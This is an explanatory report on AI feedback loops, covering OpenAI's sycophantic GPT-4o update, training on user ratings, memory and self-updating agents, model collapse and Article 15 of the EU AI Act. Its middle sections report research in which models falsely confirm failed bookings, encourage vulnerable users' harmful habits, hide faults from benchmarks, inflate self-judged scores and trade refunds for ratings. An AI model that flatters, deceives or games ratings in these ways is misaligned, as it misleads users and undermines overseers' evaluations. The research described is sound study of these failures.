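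OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that score answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI initially judged that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

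A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 5 for quality and 9 for approval. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, then:

honest answer = 8 − 3w, flattering answer = 5 + 4w

Training favours flattery once w exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. If w starts at 0.10 and each of three changes adds 0.15, training still favours the honest answer after any single change. All three together raise w to 0.55, and training then favours flattery, which a developer would not discover by testing each change separately.

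### Tests and trials before release

OpenAI tested the update with offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model while others kept the old one, and the results seemed to show that people liked the new version.

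The A/B test was a weak check for flattery. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users rate flattering answers higher, a model trained on their ratings should do well in a test that counts them.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

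In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the winning version was known internally as HH. Four employees told them it had stood out in the A/B tests partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

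Many users complained as soon as the update reached everyone. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The people who complained in public were not a random sample, so the A/B test may still have been accurate about the average user. Users may also enjoy flattery in a single answer but find it tiresome after a week, which would fit OpenAI's explanation about short-term feedback.

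### Why accuracy tests miss sycophancy

An accuracy test compares the model's output with a true answer, which exists for a mathematics problem but may not for a request for advice about a business plan. Even if the plan later fails, OpenAI usually won't find out. A thumbs-up is quick and easy to collect in place of a true answer, but it measures whether the user liked the response rather than whether the response was accurate.

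Suppose that 100 users describe bad plans to a chatbot. Half of those who get a warning give a thumbs-up, compared with 90% of those who get encouragement. An update then cuts the number of warnings from 80 to 30, without affecting the chatbot's knowledge of facts:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Factual test questions answered correctly | 90% | 90% |
| Thumbs-up from users with bad plans | 58% | 78% |
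| Users with bad plans who get a warning | 80% | 30% |

A developer that sees only the first two rows would conclude that the model has improved. To notice the harm, it has to suspect the problem first and run a separate test for the third row. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so such a test was feasible well before the update.

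### Promised changes and later models

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including personality and deception, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates and their known limitations, and let some users opt in to an early "alpha" test. These commitments were voluntary, and the EU AI Act's accuracy duty for high-risk systems does not generally apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

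In its first account, OpenAI also said it planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This could correct for flattery only if users soon tire of it.

The rollback only partly fixed the problem, because the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The company kept the March version because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

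When training GPT-5, its next main model, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives an average sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model, where lower is better. This is limited evidence, because a model should do well on a measure that resembles its training reward. Early A/B tests in real conversations are more persuasive, with sycophantic answers 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* records that the company added further evaluation sets in October 2025, including one for emotional reliance.

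User preferences still influenced GPT-5, which launched with a router, a component that decides which model should answer each request. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals that included users' preferences, their switches between models, and measured correctness. This is online learning, though it affects which model answers rather than what each model writes.

Users can also influence a chatbot through the company's management. Some users disliked GPT-5 because they found it colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company under that pressure could make its chatbot more agreeable again without training on users' ratings. OpenAI was still working on excessive agreeableness in October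 2026, when PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian trade press article, described a growing effort to make ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong.

### How far the loop went

In the full feedback loop, users reward agreement, training makes the model more agreeable, and the next ratings come from people who use the more agreeable model. OpenAI's accounts support some of these steps better than others:

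| Step | Support in OpenAI's accounts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI trained the model on users' ratings | Stated as fact |
| Ratings favour agreeable answers | Stated as something that happens sometimes, without figures |
| Training on ratings made the model more agreeable | Described as likely, alongside other causes |
| Trial users liked the new model, which led to its release | Stated as fact |
| Ratings of the more agreeable model trained a later one | Not mentioned, so an inference |

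The incident therefore shows most of one cycle of the feedback loop. There may have been an earlier cycle, because OpenAI said in its first account that user ratings are part of how it normally shapes its models, and the March version was already sycophantic. But the March version could have become sycophantic for other reasons.

A second pass through the loop could strengthen the effect even if nobody's tastes changed. Suppose 1,000 people rate answers, and half prefer agreement and half prefer candour. If 200 of those who prefer candour get annoyed and stop using the chatbot, 500 of the remaining 800 raters prefer agreement, so their share rises from 50% to 63%. This would be a sampling loop in Pagan and colleagues' classification. If the annoyed users instead stay and click thumbs-down, their ratings counteract the effect.

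People's judgements of a chatbot may also change as they use it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as slightly more competent with each session, whether or not it personalised its answers. Ratings can therefore rise even if the model doesn't improve. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found both effects after three weeks of exposure. People who find human company more of an effort might then rate an agreeable chatbot more highly, though this is a guess.

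### Training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the complete feedback loop with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model talked with other language models that played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers then trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated examples, and the new version produced the conversations for the next round.

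Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

In another setting, which resembled therapy, simulated users described problems such as gambling or smoking. Most gave high ratings to sound advice, but a minority gave them to answers that encouraged the harmful habit. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell the groups apart by details in the users' background descriptions, such as a tendency to follow suggestions without question. The result also held when the descriptions did not call these users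 gullible. Training favours a model that can distinguish the groups because reward is highest when each group gets the answers it rates well.

Such a narrow fault is hard to find. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from a group that makes up 2% of users. Williams and colleagues also tested the models on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. The models often scored about the same as before training, even when every user in the training population rewarded harmful answers. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting did so, the scores did not change.

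To reduce the harmful behaviour, the researchers mixed in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total. This had little effect on the behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, this stopped the false confirmations but left the model steering users away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. Cursor's coding model had similarly avoided a penalty by asking questions instead of attempting risky edits.

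The experiment shows what training on ratings can produce, but not how often that happens. Williams and colleagues designed settings in which the best-rated behaviour was harmful, and they acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. They found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are also small and old by the standards of 2026. Their result is still relevant to the GPT-4o case. OpenAI's update flattered people so widely that users noticed within a day or two. If it had affected only one user in fifty, most of those who complained would not have encountered the problem.

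### Loops without any training

A feedback loop can also form within a model's context, the text it works from during a task. The model produces something, receives a reaction and tries again, with the earlier attempts and reactions still in view. Its parameters don't change. Each cycle takes seconds or minutes, far less time than it takes for a model's outputs to be published and then collected by developers for training.

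In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 play both the author and the judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. This cycle ran five times for each of 23 essays written by people. Three human annotators per essay scored every version by the same written criteria without seeing earlier versions.

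The judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores with each rewrite, and in the last round the human scores fell, except for grammar and punctuation, where both kept rising. When the researchers gave the same essays to a fresh copy of the judge without the earlier exchange, its scores stayed close to the humans', so the inflation came from the repeated exchange rather than from a general weakness of the model as a judge. The inflation largely disappeared when the author and the judge were given different amounts of the earlier dialogue, and it was milder with GPT-4.

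This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured score without achieving what the score is meant to represent. Pan and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment by another team, whose lead author is also named Pan, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more engagement from simulated readers. The tweets became more toxic as engagement rose. This differs from the essay experiment, where the judge overstated the quality it was meant to measure, because the tweets did improve on their target but caused harm that the target left out.

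Newer models still have the problem. *COBALT* (2026) tested how models revise computer programs when some of the test cases are wrong. A correct program fails a faulty test, so a model that changes the program to pass that test can break the program. Even the latest models in the study often followed the incorrect feedback. Training on examples with faulty tests only partly solved the problem.

### Memory in newer chatbots

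Many chatbots now keep notes about their users, so one conversation affects the next. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people, an average of 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person was at fault in any way.

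Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time when it had no information about the user. A memory profile distilled from the user's conversations raised that rate by an estimated 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic even after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so personal information isn't the only cause. *OP-Bench* (2026) similarly found more deferential language with memory on. OpenAI had said that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy in GPT-4o, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

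*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies personal agents that decide for themselves what to save. In one of its 1,600 tasks, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and recommends a method of cataloguing everything. The agent saves this as the user's preference. In a new chat, the user doesn't mention the method and asks for a decluttering guide for clients, and the agent tells the clients to catalogue every item.

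Across 16 models, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it, compared with 35.6% where it had not. Part of this gap could arise because agents save claims they already find convincing. But when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, the gap was still 28.4 percentage points. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by stating an opinion as fact.

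Newer models failed much less often overall. With one of the two agent programs, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6-Sol. But the latest models from four developers still failed more often when the agent had saved a claim to memory (40.8%) than when it had not (16.8%).

### Agents that update themselves

Some agents store records of their own past work so that they can repeat what succeeded. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the risk when an agent saves highly rated interactions and reuses them in situations that look similar. As with thumbs-up training, approval determines what the system learns, but with these agents nobody reviews a new version before it goes into use.

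In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent with such a memory and tested its safety every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much worse. They found in the logs that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It had then begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, at the company's expense.

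Memory can also weaken safety when the stored lessons have nothing to do with safety. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarise strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. With those strategies in its context, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Models that retrained their own parameters on self-generated tasks became less safe more gradually, even when the tasks contained nothing harmful. Periodic tests have a fair chance of catching a gradual decline, but one customer's rating can change an agent the day after it passes a test.

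These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and the refund simulation tested the agent on only ten queries. *MemEvoBench* (2026) supports the general finding. In its separate benchmark, biased user feedback and contaminated memories made agents less safe, and removing the memory substantially reduced unsafe answers.

Simple instructions help somewhat. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below where it started. Mao and colleagues tested remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. A strong instruction not to save users' claims reduced failures from about 36% to 30%, roughly the rate in runs where the agent had saved nothing. It helped less when the user took the claim back in conversation than when the user asked the agent to correct the note.

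OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update for everyone by restoring one earlier model. With self-updating agents, each user's copy has its own notes, which remain after the provider restores the model. The provider would also have to find and correct those notes, or keep earlier copies of every agent's memory that it could restore.

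## Generative models trained on generated data

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, and earlier models now write a growing share of it. Model collapse is the damage that can result when each generation of models learns from the previous one's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish two stages. In early collapse, a model loses rare content, such as unusual words or little-known facts. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied. Unlike the GPT-4o loop, this one doesn't depend on users' ratings of answers, because the answers themselves become training data.

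Three kinds of error can build up over the generations. A training set is finite, so chance leaves some things out of it. The model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and the training procedure may be imperfect. The first kind alone is enough to cause collapse.

### The simplest case

Draw n random numbers from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with variance σ². Fit a normal distribution to them, draw n new numbers from the fit, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which makes the observed numbers as probable as possible, sets the mean to their average x̄ and the variance to

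s² = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so this estimate is slightly too small. On average it equals (1 − 1/n) × σ². The next round starts from the smaller variance and loses the same fraction again, so after k rounds

expected variance = σ² × (1 − 1/n)ᵏ

With n = 100, each round removes on average 1% of the remaining variance, so about 37% is left after 100 rounds. With n = 10, about the same share is left after ten rounds. A few runs with a large variance pull these averages up, and a typical run with n = 100 keeps only about 13% after 100 rounds.

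Statisticians usually correct the variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance in each run still shrinks to zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a percentage rise doesn't offset an equal percentage fall. A 50% rise followed by a 50% fall, for example, leaves 75% of the original variance. The mean also drifts, since nothing pulls it back to its original value.

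The same process removes rare words. A word that occurs once in a large corpus has about a 37% chance of being absent from a new corpus of the same size drawn in the same proportions. Once absent, it can't return. Suresh and colleagues show that a word with λ occurrences in the original corpus survives k rounds with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k), so a word with 1,000 occurrences is almost certain to survive 100 rounds. Their upper bound on the chance that a word with one occurrence survives 100 rounds is about 3%.

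Collapse is slow in these examples when the samples are large, and language models learn from trillions of words. This kind of error therefore takes a very long time to affect common content, but it affects rare content sooner.

### A language model trained on its own text

Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on a set of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. The fine-tuned model generated a continuation of each passage in the training set. These continuations formed a training set of the same size for the next generation of the model, and so on.

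The researchers measured error by perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 over the generations when the researchers kept none of the original data, but performance fell only slightly when they mixed in a random 10% of it each time.

The rise in perplexity to 28 is a clear decline in performance, but far from total failure, since the model's perplexity was 115 before any fine-tuning. The text samples look worse than that figure suggests. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced.

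The way the models generated text probably sped up the loss of variety. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of picking words at random in proportion to their probability. Always choosing the more likely answer amplifies a skew, as Taori and Hashimoto showed with their example of nurses and doctors.

### Replacing data and adding to it

In the main version of that experiment, each generation's text replaced the previous training set. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding the new text to all the earlier data. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Test error rose with each generation when generated stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when the earlier stories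 were kept and the new ones added.

Adding data also makes the training set larger, which could have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers ran a third version whose training sets grew at the same rate but contained only generated text. Error still rose, though more slowly, so keeping the original data mattered. However, those original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed reference set, not of human writing in particular.

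The mathematics is simplest for linear regression, where each fitted model supplies the outcomes for the next training set. Let c be the error of the first model, which learns from real data. After k rounds:

replacing: error = c × k

adding: error = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²), which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c

When old data stay in the training set, round i supplies only 1/i of it. The noise from that round is multiplied by 1/i, so its contribution to squared error is multiplied by 1/i², and the sum of these contributions stays bounded. If the set grows but contains only the latest model's output, each round's contribution is multiplied by 1/i instead, and the sum grows without limit.

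| Rounds | Replacing | Growing set of generated data only | Adding to the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0c | 1.0c | 1.0c |
| 10 | 10c | 2.9c | 1.55c |
| 100 | 100c | 5.2c | 1.63c |

The two papers' findings are compatible because their focus differs. Shumailov and colleagues mainly studied what happens without the original data, and their result with 10% of it retained agrees with that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also define collapse differently, as error that grows without limit, so a model that loses rare content while its average error stays steady has not collapsed in their sense. In their experiment with generated faces, adding data preserved broad features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared and error still rose slowly.

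Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers. They point out that perplexity in an earlier version of the OPT-125m experiment rose, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer also worked on the 2024 paper, so the 2025 paper partly defends his own result.

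Adding new data to old is much closer to actual practice than replacing it. Existing web text mostly stays available when a new model comes out, and developers keep their old collections. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. But developers also select from what they have, so the share of old human text in each training set may shrink. Schaeffer and colleagues report that error seems to stabilise in experiments with such selection, though nobody had proved that it must.

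New human text also helps. Hardt calculates that if half of every training set is fresh human text and half comes from the latest model, the first model's errors halve each round and fall below a tenth of their original size after four rounds. If the developer also keeps all the earlier text, the same reduction takes roughly 100 rounds, because the old errors stay in the pool. Keeping earlier text therefore limits new damage but slows recovery from old damage. The calculation assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the sampling error that removes rare words.

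According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a proof of "strong model collapse" shows that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is consistent with the upper limit on error, since error can stay below a limit and still stop falling. But the proof applies to a simplified setting, and experiments with carefully generated text have produced better models.

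### How much web text is generated

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. It estimates that 24% of pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

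Two other studies looked at English text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also used Common Crawl, and *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled new websites from the Internet Archive.

| Study | Text | Date | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages | August 2026 | 24% |
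| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites | Mid-2025 | About 35% |

The studies agree that the share of generated text has risen steeply, but they disagree on how high it is. Some of the differences arise because much of the web is older than ChatGPT, so the share is higher among new pages than among all pages. The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is harder to explain. Visokay and colleagues corrected for generated text that detectors miss, while Bestvater and colleagues reported only what their detector flagged, but this may not account for the whole gap. The figure for dated pages is also uncertain, because Pew Research Center, which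 published the study, found dates on only 10% to 15% of pages.

Generated text is also spread unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate its share at about 6% on .edu and .gov pages and 30% on .com pages. It was 12% on the sites with the most important links and 28% on the least connected ones. A developer could avoid much of it by favouring prominent sites, but would lose text from small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, which probably include some of the web's rarest human writing.

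### Whether current models have suffered

Leading language models kept improving while the share of AI-generated content on the web rose, so general collapse has not happened. This is weaker evidence about how well models handle rare content. More computing power and better training methods could hide a loss of that ability, and a test that averages over common tasks would hardly detect it.

Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written websites were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other websites were, but found no significant fall in factual accuracy as generated text became more common. The similarity is a reason for concern about future training data, but it isn't evidence of model collapse, because a model trained entirely on human text can also write repetitively.

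Training on deliberately generated text can improve a model. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a Meta study of more than 1,000 language models, found that when there was plenty of data, models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text, and models trained only on generated textbooks did notably worse on many kinds of text.

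*It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, describes a 600-million-parameter model trained entirely on text that the researchers generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. With equal computing power, this model scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions than a model trained on Wikipedia itself and one trained on educational documents. It did much worse than similar-sized models from other developers on some tests of broad web knowledge, which the researchers attribute to the limited range of their source articles.

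These successes don't refute the collapse experiments. The generated text came from stronger models and stayed tied to real documents, and the developers chose how much to use. The PleIAs team also had to specify the type, style and difficulty of each question to get variety, because a single large model kept producing similar questions even when its instructions changed. Generated text that a developer collects from the web by accident has none of these safeguards.

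Filtering generated text out of web data can also remove rare human writing, which is part of what the filtering is meant to protect. If a filter wrongly discards 1% of ordinary human writing and 20% of writing in an unusual dialect, the dialect's share of the remaining human text falls by about a fifth. *Position* (2026), a paper on small language communities, warns that detectors may remove rare but authentic language and leave generated text in place. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of the generated text in a non-English benchmark, so they used it only for English.

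Developers could instead train models only on text from before ChatGPT, which the leading developers already have. This would avoid the feedback loop, but the models would contain no information about later events, so developers would have to accept drift.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare content, though they do not know how much or how fast, and they do not expect a catastrophic decline. The evidence so far supports this forecast better than it supports either the fear that models will become useless or the view that adding data has solved the problem.

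### A loop through a shared environment

One company's generative model writes a text, a user publishes it, and another company collects it as training data. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes this as an unintentional interaction between models through their data. To each developer, text from other companies' models looks like drift from outside, and the feedback loop forms only through the developers' combined output. In the earlier cases, by contrast, one organisation used the system and held most of the relevant records. A hospital can log its alerts, a lender can approve some applicants at random, and OpenAI could withdraw its update.

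No single provider can therefore stop this feedback loop. If one company's models had written a fifth of the generated pages in August 2026, removing those pages would have cut the generated share of the web only from 24% to about 20%. Withdrawing the models would not have removed the pages already online. A provider may keep records of what its own models wrote, but it can't see which texts users published or what other companies' models wrote.

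It is also unclear whether training on output from a mixture of models lessens or worsens collapse. Most experiments train each model on its predecessor's output, and Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether the damage persists across different developers' models. Mixing might dilute errors peculiar to one model but reinforce tendencies that many models share.

Shumailov and colleagues suggest that developers share the information needed to trace where text came from. Each company would have to do the work of marking its own output, while much of the benefit would go to competitors that train on web text. Companies with large collections of web text from before 2022 also have less reason to take part than newcomers, who can no longer collect text from the web without picking up generated text.

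## Accuracy and robustness under Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently. High-risk systems include some regulated products, such as certain medical devices, and systems for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. The provider must meet these requirements. A provider is an organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system, such as a hospital that buys a sepsis model. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

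The duties in Article 15 don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses and to August 2028 for regulated products. A marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the Act with these changes. Article 15 does not mention drift, and it mentions feedback loops only in systems that "continue to learn" after release, a phrase that can be read in two ways.

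### Consistent performance

Article 15(1) requires providers to design and develop a system so that it performs consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "throughout [its] lifecycle", so a good test score at release is not enough. This is the Act's broadest safeguard against drift, since it applies whether the cause is a new disease, a recession or the system's own influence on its data. But because the duty concerns design and development, a provider may be able to argue that its design was sound if performance falls for a reason nobody could have foreseen.

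The Act sets no figure for an appropriate level of accuracy or robustness. Under Article 8, that level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. Article 9 allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent". "Lifecycle" could mean only the years in use or everything from design to retirement. Both readings cover drift, which occurs during use, so the meaning of "consistent" matters more. Nolte and colleagues note that machine learning researchers often measure consistency by a metric's variance over time, and that low variance could count as consistent performance.

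Variance alone would be a poor test for drift. Suppose two systems have the following accuracy over four quarters:

| Accuracy by quarter | Average | Variance (squared percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 84%, 90%, 84% | 87% | 9 |
| 90%, 88%, 86%, 84% | 87% | 5 |

The second system has the lower variance even though it gets worse every quarter, because variance doesn't depend on the order of the results. A useful rule would also need a minimum level and a check for a downward trend.

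Accuracy can also decline for one group without showing in the overall figures, as with the self-employed applicants in the earlier lending example. Nolte and colleagues conclude from the Act's documentation rules that providers should measure accuracy both overall and for the specific groups on which the system is meant to be used.

### Declared accuracy

Article 15(3) requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Nolte and colleagues observe that the provider chooses the metric, and that choice can greatly change the result. The original Epic sepsis model had an AUC of 0.87 or 0.47 at the same hospital, depending on which predictions the researchers counted. A provider could truthfully declare either figure, so the declaration is of little use unless the instructions also explain how the provider measured it.

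Article 13 also requires the instructions to cover the level of accuracy and robustness that deployers can expect, along with any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. These could include a new edition of the diagnostic codes or a missing blood count for a sepsis model, or a recession for a credit model. The provider must also state the system's expected lifetime, what maintenance it needs and how often. If a kidney-injury model needs recalibrating every year, hospitals should be able to learn that from its instructions.

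These are the closest the Act comes to a warning about drift. They help deployers that can act on them, but a hospital that knows its model may deteriorate still needs the data and staff to detect when it does. Providers also can't disclose circumstances that nobody foresaw.

Article 15(2) requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, which may eventually make declarations easier to compare. It doesn't require providers to use those benchmarks or methods.

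### Resilience and backup plans

Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that arise within the system or its environment, particularly through interaction with people or other systems. This seems stricter than the "appropriate level" in Article 15(1). Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by treating "appropriate" as the general principle and "as resilient as possible" as its specific meaning for robustness. Providers may still balance robustness against the Act's other requirements, so they don't have to maximize it.

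It is unclear whether drift counts as an inconsistency in the environment. A software update that changes how a hospital records a variable fits the wording easily. An ageing population fits less well, because nothing has gone wrong. Nolte and colleagues favour a broad interpretation, equating robustness in the Act with what researchers call non-adversarial robustness. This includes coping with changes in data, such as different-looking images from a new X-ray machine.

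AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, explicitly tells providers to monitor both input shift and concept drift. Much of the disagreement may not matter in practice, because a large enough fall in accuracy could breach Article 15(1) whatever its cause.

Gaming is also hard to classify under Article 15. Someone who pays off a credit card balance just before applying for a loan has not caused a fault. Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit a system's weaknesses, but it would be hard to call the repayment an attack, since the balance really is low. If many applicants do this and the model becomes less accurate, Article 15(1) is again the most relevant rule.

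Article 15(4) also allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. AESIA's example is a police system that detects false crime reports and runs in several data centres, so a failure in one doesn't interrupt the service. This protects against an outage but not against drift, because every copy contains the same model and makes the same mistakes.

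In another AESIA example, a system that ranks employees for promotion lacks information about some of them. It alerts staff to the gaps and produces an alternative ranking, using employees with complete records to estimate the missing information. The estimates are reliable only if employees with and without complete records are otherwise alike. The same assumption limits some methods of reject inference in lending.

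A fail-safe plan can help against drift if unusual data trigger it. Recital 75, one of the Act's explanatory passages, suggests mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. The University of Michigan's hospital did something similar by hand when it paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020. But under concept drift the inputs may look normal, so an automatic boundary check would not trigger. Stopping the system is safe only if the deployer has another way to do the work.

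### Testing and data before release

Article 9 requires providers to test a system before release, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they set in advance. This prevents a provider from trying ten metrics and reporting only the one with the best result. Suppose a lender requires 95% confidence that its model is right at least 85% of the time. The model gets 88% of 1,000 test cases right, with a margin of error of two points, so it passes. If input shift later lowers its accuracy by six points, to 82%, it would fail the same test, so the threshold protects borrowers from drift only if the lender repeats the test.

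The Act partly requires this. Risk management under Article 9 must continue throughout a system's lifecycle and take account of data from the post-market monitoring that Article 72 requires. However, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, a provider can't prevent a recession, but it can make a credit model easy to recalibrate and warn banks when they will need to recalibrate it.

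Article 10 covers the data providers use for training, validation and testing. Under Article 10(2)(f), they must examine it for biases that are likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". They must take measures against the biases they find, and must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance with the Act. For a lender, the missing repayment outcomes of rejected applicants could be such a gap.

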